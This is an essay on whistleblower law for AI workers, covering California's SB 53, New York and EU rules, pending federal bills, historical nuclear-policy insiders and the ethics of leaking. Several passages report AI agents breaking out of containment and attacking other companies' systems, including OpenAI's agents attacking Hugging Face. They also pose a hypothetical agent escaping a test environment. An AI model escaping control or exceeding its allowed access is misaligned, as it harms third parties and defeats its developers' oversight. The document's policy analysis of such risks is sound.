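California narrowed the gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect the following January. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples. Companies seldom publish how much computing they use for training, so an engineer at another company may not know whether the law covers her employer.

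SB 53 protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

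- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some very large dangers. A cyberattack that a human criminal directs the model to carry out doesn't count under the second heading, however much damage it does. Hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened in separate incidents. Employees also have to guess how bad an accident would be before they know whether the law protects them, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that this will keep them from speaking up.

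SB 53 protects these danger reports only if they come from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include unauthorised access to a model that leads to a loss of property, so a court could decide that everyone who works on information security is covered. It could also limit the term to a few members of the safety team.

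The rest of SB 53 may help more people. Companies with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and they may not make materially misleading statements about whether they are following it. Any developer under the law must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Breaking these rules is illegal, so any employee can report a suspected breach under section 1102.5. For example, an engineer may be able to show that her company skipped a promised test even if she can't show that 50 people might die.

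### Where SB 53 reports go

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger to the state attorney general, a "federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The law also doesn't explicitly protect employees who go public, even in an emergency.

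Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited SB 53 with providing a secure channel and requiring companies to remind staff of their rights.

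One flaw in SB 53 is that employees may use the anonymous reporting channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone with an honest hunch could follow the procedure, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated. The law also doesn't explicitly forbid a company from finding out who wrote a report, which would be easier if only a small team had access to the channel.

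An employee who sues over retaliation gets the same favourable burden of proof as a nuclear worker under section 211. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether it would frighten other covered employees. The state can fine a company no more than $10,000 for each act of retaliation, whereas a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of $1 million.

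It is also unclear what the authorities would do with an employee's report. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law, so an employee could be safe from retaliation and still see nothing happen. George Galatis similarly saw no action when he first took his concerns about the fuel pool to the NRC. From January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised information about these disclosures. That report should give the first official indication of whether anyone is using the law.

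### How SB 53 shrank

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected far more people. San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, restricted the protection to employees in safety roles. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill also stopped covering contractors, and its maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and companies frequently hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

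The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told the newspaper that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. His office would not name the people involved, but confirmed that he had talked to TechNet, a trade group for AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, gave reasons for the changes. Companies had warned that insiders might reveal proprietary information, and Gandhi thought that protecting too many people would lead some to use the law unfairly.

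Some changes strengthened the bill. The threshold dropped from 100 deaths or serious injuries in an earlier version to 50 in the final law. The earlier version also banned only rules and policies that silenced staff, which might have let a company put the same restriction in an individual contract. The final law bans such contracts too, so a company could no longer use an agreement like OpenAI's old exit papers to stop a covered employee from making a protected report.

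SB 53 lets a covered employee report a foreseeable catastrophic risk before it has hurt anyone. The newspaper's criticism therefore also went too far when its comparison of whistleblower laws listed SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. The law's list of critical safety incidents mostly covers deaths and injuries that have already happened, but that list helps define who is a covered employee, not which dangers they may report.

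The newspaper was right that SB 53 is narrow. Federal laws for aviation and rail protect contractors as well as employees, and cover safety hazards that break no rule. California's own health care law protects patients who report unsafe conditions. An expert panel that Newsom set up recommended protecting AI companies' contractors and third parties too. Laws for other industries covered lawful dangers years before SB 53 did, though Wiener called the bill "a very bold new step" for covering them.

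### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, regulates frontier AI companies but leaves whistleblowing to the state's existing general labour law. That law protects people in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers contractors, doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule, and can apply to a serious threat to a single person. AI workers therefore have broader protection in New York than in San Francisco, where far more of them work.

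The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. It requires member countries to protect people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, volunteers and shareholders. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it also extends to family members, which would be useful in San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. People can report within the company or directly to the authorities. As a last resort, or in an emergency, the directive can also protect them if they go to the press.

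The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Reports are supposed to concern breaches of the AI Act, so the EU has a gap like California's. It is probably smaller, because the act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most powerful models, and ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach. Someone in California could also report to the AI Office, but the national laws of EU countries provide the protection from dismissal, and they probably would not cover a job in San Francisco.

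SB 53 may not survive in its present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. Section 1102.5 and New York's labour law should be harder to challenge this way, since neither is specifically about AI.

### What Congress has proposed

The strongest federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced on May 15, 2025. It went to the Senate committee that handles health, education and labour. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a matching bill in the House.

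The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law related to AI
- a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security
- a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire the most advanced AI systems.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Its security provision would cover a warning like William Saunders's claim that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's models. The bill would protect employees who told a member of Congress, testified to a committee, or went to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to fix the problem.

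The bill would protect reports of a failure to respond to a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. It may therefore not cover an engineer who is the first to notice a problem and tells her manager before the company has had a chance to respond. A court would probably not want to punish her for speaking too soon, but it would be safer for Congress to protect the first warning explicitly.

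An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days, about half the wait under section 211. If the employee won, the U.S. Senate text would require the employer to give back the job, pay double the lost wages with interest, and cover legal costs and other losses. The text allows up to six years to sue, but the employee must first have filed a complaint under the rules for airline workers, which allow only 90 days, so someone who spent a few months looking for a lawyer could miss the 90-day deadline.

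Under the bill, no contract could take away these rights, and a company could not force an employee into private arbitration first. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this would help people only after they had spoken, and that staff who don't know a non-disclosure agreement is unenforceable may stay silent. They want Congress to copy the SEC's rule against imposing such agreements, under which one company paid $18 million, and to state that taking back someone's equity is retaliation. The bill's ban on discrimination "in any other manner" might already cover equity, but employees could wait years for a court to decide.

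### Where the federal bills stand

None of these protections had become federal law by early December 2026. In June, Grassley and his co-sponsor Chris Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already included them.

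Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's version had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee. The newest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. Its titles on weapons purchases and research include a trial of security tools for AI systems but no section on AI whistleblowers. Negotiators may still have kept the amendment, because an employment rule for private companies would fit better elsewhere, perhaps in the division called "Other Matters".

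The Great American AI Act is a much broader proposal with its own whistleblower protections. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so AI workers in California could lose protection if the federal replacement is weaker.

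In July members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a House bill based on part of that draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Because it is a separate bill, it doesn't automatically include the whistleblower terms in the Great American AI Act. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems and pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

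### Whom can a worried engineer tell?

A hypothetical engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco thinks a test environment is unsafe because an AI agent could get out of it and damage other companies' systems. She expects tens of millions of dollars in damage but no deaths, and as far as she knows, the company is breaking no law. Her managers have seen the problem and decided to carry on.

The table shows whether the law would protect her if she told each of five people. For comparison, the last two rows cover the reactor engineer, who is reporting a violation of nuclear safety rules, and the war planner, who is reporting a secret danger that isn't a policy dispute.

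| Worker and law | Manager | State official | Congress | Third-party evaluator | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco engineer, section 1102.5 | No | No | No | No | No |
| San Francisco engineer, SB 53 | No | No | No | No | No |
| The same engineer in New York, state labour law | Yes | Yes, usually after telling the employer | Yes, usually after telling the employer | No | No |
| The same engineer in the EU, Whistleblower Directive | No, unless the danger breaches the AI Act | No, unless the danger breaches the AI Act | Not a listed route | No | No, unless it is a breach and the conditions for going public apply |
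| San Francisco engineer, AI Whistleblower Protection Act if Congress passes it | Yes | Yes, if the official works for a regulator or law enforcement agency | Yes | No | No |
| Reactor engineer, section 211 | Yes | Yes, when testifying in an official proceeding | Yes, when testifying | No | Not listed |
| War planner, intelligence whistleblower rules | Yes | No, and it may be a crime | Yes, through the official procedure | No, and it may be a crime | No, and it may be a crime |

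The engineer in San Francisco has no protection under either California law, even for telling her own manager. The war planner can at least report the danger to a supervisor or, by the official route, to Congress. But the engineer is much freer to speak anyway, because the company can fire her and perhaps sue her, while the war planner could go to prison.

If the company's published framework had promised to isolate its test environments, she could report a suspected breach of SB 53 to her manager or a state agency, and section 1102.5 would protect her. A careful employee should therefore read the framework before reporting a concern. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because specific commitments are easier to breach.

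The federal bill would protect her without that search. She would still need to be careful about what she hands over, because the bill covers only "lawful" acts and doesn't mention trade secrets. If she wasn't reporting a breach of law, a company might argue that giving an official its confidential designs was unlawful. She could reduce that risk by describing the danger and leaving out technical details the official doesn't need.

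### Does the law protect the three fired researchers?

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 probably have no whistleblower claim over anything they told an outside safety group. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that California law protects reports to the government or within the company, not to "private third parties or the press", as Nolan reported. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to outside safety groups either, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not have protected them.

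They would have a better case if they had been fired partly for something they said inside OpenAI. All three worked on safety, so each could plausibly claim to be a covered employee under SB 53. If one of them had told a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of OpenAI's framework, that person would still have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and Mikita Balesni's belief about OpenAI's motives would not be enough. If the person did show this, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

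They could also dispute the facts, since they deny sharing any confidential information outside the company. But without a protected report, they would not be whistleblowers and would need another legal ground for challenging the dismissals, such as a term in their contracts.

Their former colleagues now have a clearer way to report concerns. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the firings as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. Section 1102.5 would protect employees who gave his office evidence of suspected lawbreaking.

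### How far should protection go?

The case for wider protection is strongest for reports to the government. Regulators have few other ways to find out about AI companies' unreleased models, and Senator Coons has expressed concern about "how much more tech companies know" than regulators and the public (Senator Coons's office, 2025). Protecting whistleblowers also places little burden on companies. Bullock and Arnold note that a company can comply with the federal bill by not retaliating, without delaying a product or filling in a form. Even in the closely regulated securities market, the SEC has found insiders useful enough to pay 444 of them more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

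Supporters also want to protect more people. The federal bill covers people a company pays, but academics and volunteers often test AI models without pay, and a company can cut off their access if they find something embarrassing. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the SEC's programme has rewarded outsiders for years, so Congress would have a precedent to follow.

The main argument against broad protection is that people could use it to take company secrets. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's engineer and obtain valuable research without paying for it. This risk is a good reason to control who receives the information, but it doesn't justify SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, because the size of a danger doesn't affect how safely the attorney general can keep a secret. The institute suggests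 sending reports to a designated government office that can store them securely, which would solve most of the problem.

Disclosure to the press is a harder case. AIWI (2026) recommends that the federal bill protect public disclosure when reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This would bring American law closer to the EU's and give employees a last resort if a regulator ignored them. But the proposal shares a weakness with the "right to warn" letter's fourth principle, because the employee would have to judge whether reporting had failed, and a court could review that judgement only after the information was public.

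Bullock supports stronger protection for AI whistleblowers but thinks the law "probably shouldn't" protect disclosures to private safety groups. A private group has no public duty to keep a company's secrets or act on a warning, and it would be hard to write a definition that included careful evaluators but excluded a competitor's friends. But a researcher investigating an accident may need to speak frankly to an evaluator the company has invited in. If Congress requires outside audits, it could list the approved auditors as people staff may lawfully report to, so that both employees and companies would know who might receive company secrets.

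## Did the disclosures change policy?

A policy that changes after an insider speaks may have been about to change anyway. To credit the disclosure, one has to know what changed, how soon, and what officials were already doing. An insider deserves more credit if the people who made the decision cited the disclosure, and less if others were pressing for the same reform.

By that test, the best-documented changes to American nuclear policy came from people who worked in secret and told the public nothing.

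### The war plan and the locks

In February 1961 President Kennedy ordered officials to revise the basic national security policy, which guided military planning, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. Ellsberg finished a draft of his revisions on April 7. He wrote that the United States did not hold the people of the Communist countries responsible for their governments, and so did not aim to kill as many of them as possible. He also called for a reserve force and a command system that could survive an attack. An account quoted in FPIF's *Daniel Ellsberg Was a Hero Long Before the Pentagon Papers* describes him as "crusading all over official Washington" for these ideas. He expected the military to attack the draft, so he explained why the changes were necessary in a second paper, which survives as *Relation of current plans and posture to proposed requirements,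 ca. 1961*.

On May 5, 1961, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked the Joint Chiefs about giving the president several options in a general war. General Lemnitzer replied that the Chiefs agreed with the main aims, including more control over the American response and less needless destruction (*Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*, 1961). In September, White House staff argued that the existing plan might not suit the crisis over Berlin (*Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, 1961). The next plan, SIOP-63, let the president withhold attacks on any country on the target list, including China (Burr, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, 2012).

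Ellsberg probably helped change the nuclear war plan, but he was not essential. Kennedy had ordered the policy review before Ellsberg finished his draft, the head of the Marine Corps had already complained about bombing China, and the Berlin crisis made an all-or-nothing plan look unusable. Ellsberg's advantage was that he knew the plan in detail, as very few civilians did, and could present a replacement to people with the power to adopt it.

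Permissive action links are electronic locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In 1960 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into them. Committee members inspected NATO bases that November and December, then recommended electronic devices in a report to the president.

Officials worried that an ally might seize an American nuclear weapon, or that someone might make "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", in the words of a National Security Archive summary. Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there was a plan to fit locks. By May 1, 1962, Kennedy had decided to resume sending them, and officials explained the decision to senior members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy*, 1962). On June 6,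 in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those in American hands.

The evidence that the committee influenced the decision on the locks is stronger than the evidence that Ellsberg influenced the war plan, because the committee raised the idea before Kennedy took office and its recommendation closely matches his order. Unlike most insiders, its members could also visit the bases, hire experts and help find the money.

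Orders from the top did not always change what happened lower down. Bruce Blair's account of the all-zero Minuteman launch code is one example.

### How long did predelegation last?

Predelegation lasted for decades, and the one major reform on record was also secret. Defence Secretary McNamara told other officials in January 1963 that predelegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson renew the instructions, according to the National Security Archive, and Johnson did.

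Until October 1968, the instructions required a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. They applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, recommended changes on September 25, and Johnson approved them on October 15. Commanders could now make a limited response against the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, called the old rule "dangerous," and the Joint Chiefs all agreed.

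Ellsberg's claim that he had got China off the automatic target list was therefore only partly right. From 1962 a president could choose to spare China, but the emergency instructions apparently made no exception for it until 1968. The 1968 papers also set out how senior commanders, including the one in the Pacific, should pass on their authority if they were unavailable. Ellsberg had warned about this kind of further delegation, but Burr found nothing to explain why the reform came when it did. The public learned of the reform in 2012.

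Ellsberg revealed at a 1977 news conference that field commanders could order nuclear attacks, but this seems not to have changed policy. Blair's research indicates that predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s. The government released the first documents about it in 1998. The White House refused to comment, but other sources said parts of the system still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The system's present status is secret, so outsiders can't say whether or when it ended. The government may have replaced it with plans to keep a line of successors alive.

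### What followed the public disclosures?

Harold Hering's question about an irrational president does not seem to have led to any rule. In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first congressional hearing in 41 years on the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons. The senators were reacting to President Trump's threats against North Korea, not to an insider's disclosure. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, told them that officers could refuse an illegal order. A senator asked what would happen if the president insisted, and Kehler said he didn't know exactly. The witnesses urged caution about changing the law, and Congress left the president's authority unchanged.

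Ellsberg also appealed to Congress. In about 2019, campaigners delivered his book *The Doomsday Machine* to all 535 congressional offices, with a letter in which he asked members to scrap land-based missiles and fund a National Academy of Sciences study of nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Solomon (2024), in *Daniel Ellsberg's Moral Acuity Is More Necessary Than Ever*, wrote that few members had publicly acknowledged the danger, and the government went ahead with replacing the missiles. But the defence act for fiscal 2021 did order a National Academies study of the environmental effects of nuclear war. Climate scientists had long wanted more research on the subject, so Ellsberg's request is weak evidence that he prompted the study.

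Mordechai Vanunu changed what foreigners knew about Israel's arsenal, but Israel kept its policy of official silence about it and has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain's Parliament voted 472 to 117 in July 2016 to replace the Trident submarines, 14 months after William McNeilly's report. That vote is a poor test of McNeilly's influence, though, because most of his complaints were about safety and security on the existing submarines. The Navy could have fixed some of those faults quietly while telling the public he was wrong.

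### How the 2024 disclosures reached the whistleblower bills

OpenAI dropped its threat to vested equity within days of the first news article. The effect on legislation was slower. California's SB 1047, which included protections for AI whistleblowers, had already passed the state senate in May 2024, shortly before the "right to warn" letter. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, revived the whistleblower protections in SB 53 in early 2025 and only later added the rules on safety frameworks.

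The letter therefore did not give California the idea, but it probably made the idea easier to defend, since lawmakers could now point to real employees and a real contract. That influence did not last until the final vote. Late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

The link to the federal bill is more direct. Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act nine months after he questioned OpenAI about its agreements. He has a long record on whistleblower law and might eventually have turned to AI without the disclosures, but they gave him a specific abuse to address.

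Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress usually acts only after a disaster. It passed whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, and in the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. The 2024 insiders got protections for AI whistleblowers onto the agenda without a comparable disaster, but Congress still hasn't passed them.

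The disclosures had no visible effect on public opinion. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still about half in 2025. Most of the change came after the release of ChatGPT and before OpenAI's former staff went public.

### Congress after Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's post of September 8, 2026, had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described several ideas:

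- Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut down an AI system.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill by September 15, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

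The momentum lasted about three weeks. President Trump opposed regulation, and the House had only four working days left before its election recess when Solender wrote. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. The House did pass a bill on the electricity costs of data centres, a subject Coxon had not raised.

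Congressional committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Members who wanted to act could not make their leaders schedule a vote, and Coxon's warning did not change that. More proposals came in October. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes one that would place new reporting requirements on the Pentagon's large AI contractors.

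Some lawmakers were never persuaded. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee, partly so that it could study AI. Many Democrats said they would take up the issue in 2027 if they won a majority, so it may be too early to judge Coxon's effect on Congress.

### Did the resignations or the agent incidents matter more?

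Coxon resigned during a series of attacks by AI agents. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its fourth such incident the day after his post. Anyone who credits him with the events of September has to separate his influence from the effect of the incidents.

Much of the policy work was under way before OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face or Coxon's post. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill to write the federal AI standards office into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). House members introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's admission, but they had based it on a draft that was already public in June. On September 9, the day after Coxon's post, Newsom signed two bills to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. California's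 legislature had finished its session in August, so the post cannot have influenced its votes.

The incidents alone prompted the White House to act. By August 5, it was already working with AI companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The incidents also gave California's attorney general something to investigate, which a forecast of extinction could not, and led OpenAI to pause training in September.

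Resignations alone had done less. In February 2026 several people left AI companies with public warnings, and no comparable rush of proposals followed. But Coxon's warning was blunter than most of those, and colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed him. The News International plausibly credits Evan Hubinger's support with making Congress listen. The incidents had also made it easier to believe that companies might lose control of their models.

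Coxon's clearest effect may have been on the companies. Four days after his post, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and promising outside evaluators access inside Anthropic. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay without making similar commitments. Amodei may already have been planning the essay, but the timing suggests that Coxon at least hurried him. A week later, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued the companies, alleging that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law.

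Trump signed the White House accord with AI companies on September 29, but he was hardly acting on Coxon's advice, since he had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. The accord more likely came from work the White House had begun in August, though the public alarm probably gave the White House and the companies another reason to announce an agreement.

### What research on corporate fraud adds

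Economists have studied many more whistleblowers than a history of famous insiders can cover. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed weak cases, and traced who first exposed each fraud. Employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

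Employees exposed 41 percent of fraud cases in health care and 14 percent in other industries. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can receive part of what it recovers. These rewards probably explain much of the gap, although health care fraud may also be easier for staff to notice. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or had their duties changed.

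In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, Jaron Wilde (2017) found that after a whistleblower made allegations against them, companies became less likely to misreport their finances than similar companies that faced no allegations. This suggests that insiders can change companies' behaviour as well as expose it.

These findings apply best to AI workers who report a broken rule, such as a company skipping a test it promised in its published safety framework. They apply much less to workers who warn about lawful dangers. Fraud has a legal definition, an agency has the power to punish it, and investigators can confirm it by checking the accounts more easily than anyone can confirm a forecast of disaster. An engineer who thinks a lawful model is too dangerous has no recovered money to share and may have no agency to act on the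 report. Because Dyck and colleagues could study only frauds that came to light, nobody knows how many employees reported a fraud without result.

### Which disclosures moved which decisions?

The table applies the opening test to the main cases.

| Disclosure | What changed | How soon | Would it have changed anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg's policy drafts, 1961 | The president could spare China in the main war plan | About a year | Probably |
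| Joint Committee's report on NATO weapons, after its 1960 inspection | Kennedy ordered locks | About 18 months | Perhaps, but later |
| Ellsberg's news conference on predelegation, 1977 | Nothing known | | |
| Vanunu's photographs, 1986 | Foreign knowledge of Israel's arsenal, but not Israeli policy | Immediately | Probably not in such detail |
| OpenAI's leaked exit papers, 2024 | OpenAI gave up its threat to vested equity | Within a week | Probably not so soon |
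| "Right to warn" letter and SEC complaint, 2024 | Support for whistleblower clauses in California and Congress | About a year | Partly |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Company pledges and many proposals, but no federal law | Four days for the pledges | Unclear, because of the agent incidents |

The evidence that a disclosure changed policy is strongest for OpenAI's exit papers. The documents proved a specific practice, which the company could easily end and did end almost at once. The reforms of the early 1960s are also well documented, but so many officials wanted them that no single person can be credited with them. The case that Coxon influenced policy rests mostly on timing.

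Public disclosures changed policy least when a government considered the policy essential to its security. Leaders who believed that predelegation or secrecy about an arsenal deterred an enemy had a reason to keep it even when the public objected. Frontier AI companies similarly argue that they need to stay ahead of less careful rivals, which may be why they were more willing to drop a contract clause than to stop competing.

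Secrecy also biases the comparison. Historians know about the 1968 reform because the National Security Archive spent nine years trying to get one record of a meeting released. Other private warnings may have changed policy without leaving a public record.

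## When is it right to publish secrets about a catastrophic danger?

An insider who publishes a secret knowingly breaks a promise, and perhaps the law, with no guarantee that publishing will change anything. Philosophers have tried to work out what could justify that.

### Richard De George's rule for engineers

The business ethicist Richard De George wrote a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large companies who think a product is unsafe. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes it. An employee may go public if:

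- the product will do serious and considerable harm
- the employee has told their superiors
- the superiors did nothing satisfactory, and the employee then tried every other channel in the company, including the board.

Going public becomes a duty only if the employee also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and there is strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. So an employee without documents may be free to speak, but has no duty to. The version of the rule in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* covers harm from an organisation's policies as well as its products, so it can be applied to a war plan.

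An insider will rarely have strong evidence that publicity will work. Tom Devine, an American whistleblower lawyer, told Canadian legislators that people stay silent mostly because they don't think speaking will make any difference, according to openparliament.ca. De George's rule would excuse nearly all of them. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* describes a rival view, defended by the philosopher Michael Davis, that is based on guilt rather than on preventing harm. On that view, Ellsberg might have had a reason to speak even if he expected to fail, because he had helped write the guidance for nuclear war.

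### Loyalty, accusation and democracy

Sissela Bok's *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980) describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation. In her account, they dissent, breach loyalty to their colleagues, and accuse someone of neglect or abuse. A dissenter needs to have the facts right before speaking, a person who breaks with colleagues should usually talk to them first, and an accuser owes some fairness to the accused.

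Another philosopher, Ronald Duska, replies that a company isn't the sort of thing anyone can owe loyalty to, according to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press. Even if Duska is right, an employee may still owe something to the colleagues they accuse. It is also harder to say that nobody owes loyalty to a country.

*The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) examines what is wrong with leaking classified information in a democracy. Candice Delmas doesn't think a broken promise can explain the wrong, because the moral weight of a promise depends on what the person promised to do. Disloyalty can't explain it either, since some people leak out of concern for their country. Ellsberg pointed out that he had signed many secrecy agreements but sworn only one oath, to defend the Constitution. Governments also often exaggerate the harm leaks cause. Officials said the Pentagon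 Papers would endanger troops in Vietnam, but Delmas found no evidence that they did.

Delmas's own answer is that leaking is "political vigilantism". In a democracy, citizens decide collectively, through elections and laws, who may keep secrets. A leaker overrides that decision alone, in order to challenge how officials use their power. Delmas thinks this can still be right if the leaker meets three conditions:

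- The secret is serious government wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
- The leaker has tried lawful routes, unless there is reason to think they would be useless.
- The leaker takes serious care to limit the harm, for instance by editing the documents and choosing who receives them.

De George would require an insider to try every channel first, while Delmas would let them skip a hopeless one. Delmas uses this reasoning to defend Edward Snowden, because four people at the National Security Agency had raised concerns before him, and the government had harassed all four and prosecuted one. The fourth principle of the "right to warn" letter is somewhere between these positions, as it would let AI staff release confidential information after other processes have failed.

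The political theorist Rahul Sagar sets a stricter standard. In his chapter *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?*, he argues that officials may leak only information that clearly reveals wrongdoing that poses an immediate and serious threat. Leaking predelegation would have been hard to justify on those grounds, because it was a president's considered decision and not obviously wrong. It would have been much easier to justify by Delmas's standard, since voters believed that only the president could order a nuclear strike and could not debate a policy they had never heard of. Delmas has the better argument, but her test leaves each official to decide what the public ought to know.

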